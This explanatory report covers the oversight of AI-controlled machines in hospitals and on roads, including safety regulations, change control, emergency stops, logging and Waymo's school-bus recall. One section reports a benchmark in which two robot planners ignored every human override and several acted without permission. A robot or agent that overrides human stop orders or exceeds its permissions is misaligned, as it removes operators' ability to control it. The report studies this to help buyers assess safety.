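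United Nations vehicle regulations apply in countries that adopt them, including EU members, the UK and Japan but not the United States. Regulation No. 157 covers cars that keep their lane and speed automatically on motorways. When the system reaches its limits, it asks the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car usually waits at least 10 seconds before bringing itself to a stop. Ten seconds would have been enough for most of the drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's simulator, but not for the slowest.

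In January 2026 a UN working party endorsed a draft regulation for automated driving in general, including driverless cars. The draft relies on a safety case, audits of the manufacturer and monitoring of vehicles in use, and does not require a person to check individual manoeuvres.

### Checks before execution, or safe results?

| Law | What it asks for | Does it require a check on a command? |
|---|---|---|
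| EU Machinery Regulation | Safe design; enclosure or detection devices for autonomous mobile machines | Yes, an automatic one for some hazards |
| AI Act, Article 14 | People who can override or stop high-risk AI | The ability to intervene, but seldom prior approval |
| EU and US medical device law | Evidence of safety and performance | Only if the device needs one to be safe enough |
| Product Liability Directive | Compensation for damage from defects | No |
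| US vehicle law | Compliance with standards; no unreasonable risk | No general requirement |
| US workplace law | Guards, and power locked off for servicing | Physical barriers rather than checks on commands |
| Directive 3000.09 | Appropriate human judgement over force | Judgement by a person, possibly well before the shot |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Driving as safe as a careful and competent human's | No |
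| UN Regulation No. 157 | Safe motorway driving and a safe handover | A driver who can take over, with an automatic stop as backup |

Laws that require a safe result let engineers choose the method, which is useful where human checks work badly. For example, a rule that someone must approve every steering command would have made driverless taxis impossible without improving safety.

Their difficulty is that somebody has to show the result is safe before many people are exposed to it. Kalra and Paddock, of the research organisation RAND, calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. Waymo's fleet would take about 16 months to drive that far at 4 million miles a week. Nobody could ever gather comparable evidence about rare infections from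 one hospital's ventilation system.

Requirements for a check are easier to inspect. For example, an official can put a dummy in front of a robot and see whether the robot stops. But the law may cover only one hazard, such as a collision, and the manufacturer then has no duty to add a check for another. A check can also satisfy the law without working in practice. Article 14 might allow this if nobody measures how quickly the overseer reacts.

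A demanding safety target makes sense for a large fleet of similar vehicles because regulators can compare safety records over millions of miles. Hospitals, factories and laboratories have fewer machines and more varied tasks, so the case for requiring a working check is stronger there. No product law in the table clearly requires such a check for the hospital's optimiser. The hospital would have to insist on one in the contract, or refuse to let the optimiser write to the controller.

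## How are approved systems watched, changed and stopped?

Suppose the hypothetical hospital tests and approves its delivery robot. The tests covered one version of the software, on one set of hardware, in particular corridors. Automation World's *The Future Of Physical AI Will Be Built On Trust*, an opinion article in the trade press, points out that passing a safety assessment does not show that later versions will behave the same way. The hospital therefore has to know when its approval no longer applies, and how to stop the robot if something goes wrong.

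### Which changes undo an approval?

| Change | Example (illustration) | What the old tests no longer show | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model weights | The supplier retrains the robot's navigation model | How often the robot heads towards people | Driving tests; count of scanner stops |
| New tool or gripper | The laboratory arm gets a heavier gripper | Stopping distance, reach and contact force | Stopping and force tests |
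| New site | The delivery robot moves to a children's ward | Who is nearby and how they behave | Hazard list; tests with a child-sized dummy |
| Wider permissions | The laboratory agent gains access to a centrifuge | The worst injury the system could cause | The whole review |

A new gripper can affect safety even if the AI stays the same. In the earlier calculation, the laboratory arm needed a separation distance of 1.20 metres. If a heavier gripper increases the moving mass by half and the brakes exert the same force, the arm takes 0.45 seconds to brake instead of 0.3. The person walks further in that time, so the required separation rises to about 1.5 metres. A scanner still set to 1.20 metres would react too late.

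A robot's setting can also change even if the robot doesn't. If physiotherapists start using the main corridor for walking practice, the robot will operate around frailer people than the hospital planned for.

Automation World opposes treating every update as a new product, and a hospital could not afford to do so. The practical approach is to go through the safety case and repeat the tests whose results the change could affect. For example, replacing a battery with one of the same type and weight would require almost no retesting.

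These controls don't work if the supplier can update the robot without telling the hospital. For each update, the contract should require advance notice, a version number, a list of changes and a way to restore the old version. It should also let the hospital delay updates until it has tested them. Delaying a security fix can leave the robot open to attackers, so the hospital should ask the supplier to deliver security fixes separately from changes to the model.

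### Updates that a regulator approves in advance

The FDA can approve some changes to medical devices before the manufacturer makes them. McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices* explains that a "predetermined change control plan" (PCCP) lets manufacturers avoid a new submission each time they significantly modify a device. The FDA finalised its guidance on PCCPs for AI-enabled devices in December 2024, and the current version is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

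FDA review of insulin-dosing software can take months. The agency cleared one version of the iLet software eight weeks after receiving the application in 2023. It took almost six months to clear a version of the Omnipod 5 algorithm in 2025, according to a clearance letter reproduced by Innolitics, a medical-software consultancy. A manufacturer that retrained its model every three months and submitted each version could spend much of the year waiting for clearance.

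According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, and assesses their impact. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The table uses invented figures to show what a plan for the hospital's insulin pump might contain.

| Part of the plan | Contents for the insulin pump (illustration) |
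|---|---|
| Planned changes | Retrain the glucose forecast on more patients' data, up to four times a year, with the same sensor, patient group and maximum dose |
| Method | Test on patients whose data played no part in training; miss no more episodes of low glucose than the cleared version, overall or in any age group; release to 1% of pumps for two weeks; restore the old version if low glucose becomes more common |
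| Impact assessment | A forecast that is too high could cause an overdose; the dose limit and the low-glucose alarm reduce the harm but do not remove it |

If a new forecast fails the tests, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. The plan also covers only the changes it describes. The FDA's guidance sets out when a change still needs a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). For this pump, a higher maximum dose or use in young children would fall outside the plan.

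Comparing each update with the cleared version keeps small declines from compounding. If the plan instead let each forecast miss up to 2% more episodes than the one before it, after ten updates the pump could miss about 22% more than the version the FDA reviewed (1.02¹⁰ ≈ 1.22), even though every update had passed.

Another weakness of tests on recorded data is that they don't show how patients' glucose would have responded to the new model's doses, because the recorded levels resulted partly from the old model's doses. The manufacturer would also need a simulator that calculates how glucose responds to each dose, and would then need to monitor the first patients carefully.

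The manufacturer writes the plan, but the hospital should ask whether one exists, because a pump with an approved plan can start dosing differently without new clearance. The hospital could agree a similar plan with the supplier of its ventilation optimiser. That plan might allow the supplier to retrain the model monthly but not to change the permitted setpoints or the pressure monitor.

### Three ways to stop a machine

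IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop.

| Category | What happens to the power |
|---|---|
| 0 | The machine loses power to its actuators immediately |
| 1 | The power stays on while the machine brings itself to a halt, then goes off |
| 2 | The machine brings itself to a halt and the power stays on |

An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, so that the motors end up without power.

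Cutting the power to an arm bolted to a bench is usually safe. Many arms have brakes that springs clamp shut when the power fails, so the arm stops and stays where it is. But a suction gripper may drop a bottle, and an arm that has pinned someone against a wall will keep them there unless staff can release the brakes by hand.

A balancing humanoid needs power to stay upright. If a 1.5-metre robot toppled like a rigid pole, its head would hit the floor at about 6.6 metres per second, and anyone underneath could be badly hurt. A category 1 stop is safer if the robot can crouch or sit before the power is cut. A category 2 stop keeps the robot standing still with the motors on, but it doesn't qualify as an emergency stop. Neither stop works if the balance controller is faulty, so people also have to stay out of the area where the robot could fall.

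IEC 60204-1 covers machinery, not medical devices, but insulin pumps pose a similar problem because a long stop can itself harm the patient. The iLet software therefore continues delivering insulin temporarily when the glucose sensor stops sending data. According to an FDA file reproduced by Innolitics, the software then bases the background dose on the patient's past needs and accepts finger-prick readings. Patients should use this mode as briefly as possible. The Omnipod 5 has a manual mode that disables the dosing algorithm, so a patient can stop the AI and keep using the pump.

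Stopping the AI may not stop the machine. If the computer running a vision-language-action model freezes, the arm may keep moving for up to two seconds on commands it has already received. If someone shuts down the laboratory agent, a scheduler may continue to run the job files the agent left in a folder. The stop therefore has to act on the motor or its controller and clear any waiting commands.

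### Who may stop it, and how to test the stop

Anyone close enough for the delivery robot to hit, including visitors, should be able to stop it without asking permission. An unnecessary stop delays the robot by a few minutes. The hospital can't give visitors the same control over an operating theatre's ventilation, because stopping it could endanger a patient. An engineer on duty should be able to switch the ventilation back to its old fixed program at any hour.

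Someone also needs the authority to suspend every machine that runs the same software, because a fault in one copy exists in all of them. Restarting is a separate decision, and whoever makes it should know why the machine stopped and should not be someone whose work is delayed by the stoppage.

The hospital could test the delivery robot's stop as follows:

1. Load the robot to its maximum weight and run it at its highest permitted speed on the most slippery approved floor.
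2. Trigger every stop device in turn, several times each, and measure the time and distance until the robot is still.
3. Repeat the test with the AI's computer frozen and the network disconnected.
4. Release the stop button and check that the robot stays still until someone deliberately restarts it.
5. Call the person who can suspend all the robots, at night and without warning, and time how long the suspension takes.

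The longest stopping distance should be within the limit in the safety case, because the average can be acceptable even when one stop is dangerously long. The hospital should repeat the test regularly, because brakes wear, and after any change to the robot's weight, speed, brakes or control software.

### A benchmark for updates and overrides

EmbodiedGovBench, a research benchmark for whether robots stay within their permissions, also tests how they respond to upgrades and human orders. In April 2026, Qin and colleagues ran 125 scenarios in simulated homes, 25 for each of five problems: restricted actions, degraded sensors or slow responses, failed actions, software upgrades during a task, and human overrides. In one example, a robot looking for a mug could find it by opening a cabinet that it needs approval to open. If it opens the cabinet without approval, it completes the task but fails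 the governance test.

The comparison covered four planners. The first, modelled on the SayCan system, scores how feasible each proposed action is. The second is designed only to finish the task. The third writes program code to control the robot. The fourth is the task-only planner with an added layer that checks permissions and software versions, detects degraded conditions and keeps a log.

| Planner | Actions without permission | Upgrades noticed | Human overrides obeyed | Tasks completed | Overall score (0 to 1) |
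|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SayCan-style | 4.7% | 68% | 0% | 89.6% | 0.72 |
| Task-only | 34.1% | 40% | 0% | 89.6% | 0.58 |
| Code-writing | 34.1% | 40% | 40% | 88.0% | 0.64 |
| Task-only with added checks | 0% | 100% | 100% | 69.6% | 0.94 |

The first three planners finished tasks at almost the same rate, so a buyer who compared only that rate would not learn that two of them ignored every human override. Those failures are a good reason not to route a stop command through the planner.

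The added checks reduced the share of completed tasks by 20 percentage points, partly because a robot that obeys an order to stop may leave its task unfinished. The checks detected upgrades better than they handled them, and the planner scored only 0.32 out of 1 for adapting its plan to the new version.

The fourth planner scored high partly because its added checks closely match what the benchmark measures. Qin and colleagues also wrote the rules that determined the correct answers, and their SayCan-style and code-writing planners are simplified imitations of the originals. The experiment used no physical robot and did not test whether permissions that work in simulation still suit a real site.

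The overall score can mislead too. All four planners scored nearly 1 for recovering from failures, although each completed fewer than half of those tasks. The two planners that ignored every override got full marks for "override integrity". A buyer would learn more from the separate results, such as how often a robot obeys an override, than from the overall score.

### What to record

After an accident, investigators have to work out whether the model, the controller or a person caused it. The table shows a record of the patient-repositioning robot pressing too hard.

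| Item | Example (illustration) |
|---|---|
| Sensor data | Camera images; force on the patient rising from 20 to 90 newtons |
| Model version | Version 3.2, installed four days earlier |
| Proposed command | Move the arm 4 centimetres |
| Executed command | The arm moved 7 centimetres |
| Override | The nurse pressed stop 0.8 seconds after the force began to rise |

The model's command was for 4 centimetres and the arm moved 7, so the investigators should look first at the controller or the joint sensor. If the log had recorded only the executed movement, they would have suspected the model. The devices' clocks must also match, or the nurse's stop may appear to come before the problem. Some insulin pumps already help by confirming each command. An FDA review describes how the Tandem Mobi pump receives, executes and confirms commands from dosing software.

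At 200 bytes each, the delivery robot's 36,000 commands an hour take up about 7 megabytes, while a modest video stream of 5 megabits per second takes up more than 2 gigabytes an hour. The robot could therefore keep all its commands but save video only from the 30 seconds before and after a stop, impact or override. The optimiser's log needs a different rule because an infection may appear days after the pressure was wrong. Its pressure readings and setpoints are small enough to keep for years.

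The EU Machinery Regulation requires less than this. A machine's control system must be able to log interventions and the versions of safety software uploaded after sale, for five years after the upload. If the machine has self-evolving behaviour, the control system must also record data about the decisions of software-based safety systems and keep it for one year. These records are meant to demonstrate compliance when an authority asks. They might not include the delivery robot's steering commands, because its scanner performs the safety function.

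In the United States, NHTSA's Standing General Order 2021-01 requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. Since June 2025, they have had five days to report the more serious ones, including any in which the vehicle hits a pedestrian. After a Waymo taxi struck a child in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, the company told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report on 28 January.

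A crash-reporting rule doesn't capture cases where a car illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that these violations by Waymo cars in Austin, Texas, came to light largely because the school buses carried cameras.

### Waymo and the stopped school buses

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo releases new driving software, which reaches much of the fleet in mid-September |
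| 22 September | First known incident linked to the fault |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation after a media report |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs a fix in all affected vehicles |
| 1 December | Austin issues its 20th citation of the school year |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 and 14 January 2026 | Waymo vehicles pass two more school buses in Austin |
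| 9 November 2026 | NHTSA opens an inquiry into whether the fix worked |

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted, traces the fault to an August release that changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. Waymo's cars already had features that stop them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After the release, the software could wrongly classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car would drive on. Because the fault involved these older features, a test of only the new prediction method could have missed it.

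Waymo noticed a rise in such incidents, found the cause in October and issued the fix outside its normal release schedule. By the time of the recall, all the cars already had the new software, so they needed no further work.

#### Did the correction work?

The fix addressed one cause, to which Waymo linked 12 citations, all between 25 September and 14 November. Austin alone had issued 20 by 1 December, according to Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self-driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025), so at least eight had another cause or no cause that Waymo had identified. The incident on 12 January involved something else, because a remote agent wrongly told the car that the bus had no active signals.

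Based on early figures, violations seem to have slowed since the fix. Austin recorded 19 in roughly the first three months of the school year. The total had reached 23 by late January, and CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported at least four since the fix, in a period that included the winter holidays.

Later evidence is less favourable. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents NHTSA is examining happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix. This may be partly because Waymo's fleet was driving more, from about two million miles a week when NHTSA opened its first investigation to over four million by early 2026. Outsiders don't know how many school buses the cars encountered, so they can't tell whether the rate of incidents per encounter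 rose or fell.

Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a citation requires someone to record and report the violation.

Waymo was well placed to test the fix itself, since it says its cars safely navigate thousands of school-bus encounters a week. Suppose the old software failed once in 1,000 encounters. If the new software then handled 3,000 without a failure, Waymo could conclude with 95% confidence that it failed less often (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The fleet could collect that many encounters within a few weeks, provided Waymo checked every one rather than relying on citations.

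#### Who could have stopped the cars?

Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school. Five of the first 19 school bus violations came after Waymo's 5 November letter about its software updates, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. NHTSA's head of defect investigations then emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped driving at those times or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Community Impact reports that Waymo disagreed with the district's risk assessment and refused to stop.

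Waymo had an argument for continuing, since no one had been hit in these incidents and the company said its cars behaved better around school buses than human drivers. Human drivers had committed over 10,000 such violations a year in Austin before the district reduced the number. If passengers switched to ordinary cars, the children might be no safer. But human drivers make far more trips, so the totals don't show who is safer per encounter with a school bus. A software fault can also make thousands of cars repeat the same mistake.

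In another case, Waymo restricted freeway driving after its cars had trouble with freeway construction zones. The restriction was to last until the company could identify and address the causes, according to a 2026 recall report filed with NHTSA. A similar pause near schools, for the few weeks needed to check the fix, would have been a modest burden.

The people exposed to the risk could only ask for action. The NTSB was also investigating, but *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) points out that it has no power to enforce safety measures. A hospital has more power because it controls its own premises, but it should still get the right to suspend a supplier's system written into the contract before any disagreement about the risk.

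### When to reopen a review

The hospital can decide in advance which events will reopen a review and what staff should do in the meantime.

| Signal | Example (illustration) | First response |
|---|---|---|
| More overrides | Nurses stop the repositioning robot six times a month instead of twice | Slow the arm and examine the logs |
| Overrides cease | Nurses have not stopped the robot for three months | Repeat the mannequin test |
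| More near misses | The scanner stops the delivery robot 20 times a week instead of 10 | Look for a software update or a change in the corridor |
| Operation outside the approved setting | The robot enters the children's ward | Stop the robot and find out how it got in |
| An unapproved version or connection | The laboratory agent sends a command to a new centrifuge | Remove the agent's access |
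| The same fault elsewhere | Another hospital reports a wrong dose from the same pump model | Ask the manufacturer and check the pump's log |

Small variations in the counts are normal, so the hospital needs a threshold. If the scanner stops the robot ten times in an average week and the stops are independent, a week with 13 stops would be unremarkable, but a week with 20 or more would happen by chance about once in five and a half years. The hospital should also divide the count by the number of deliveries, because a robot that makes twice as many trips will probably meet twice as many people.

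The most serious events should trigger action the first time they happen, not after they reach a threshold. One serious injury, or one stop button that fails to stop the machine, should reopen the review and suspend the system's authority to act.

Near-miss counts also depend on people's willingness to report. If a ward loses its robot for a month after every report, nurses may stop reporting, and the robot will appear to have become safer. The hospital can partly avoid this by counting stops and overrides automatically and comparing the log with the nurses' reports.
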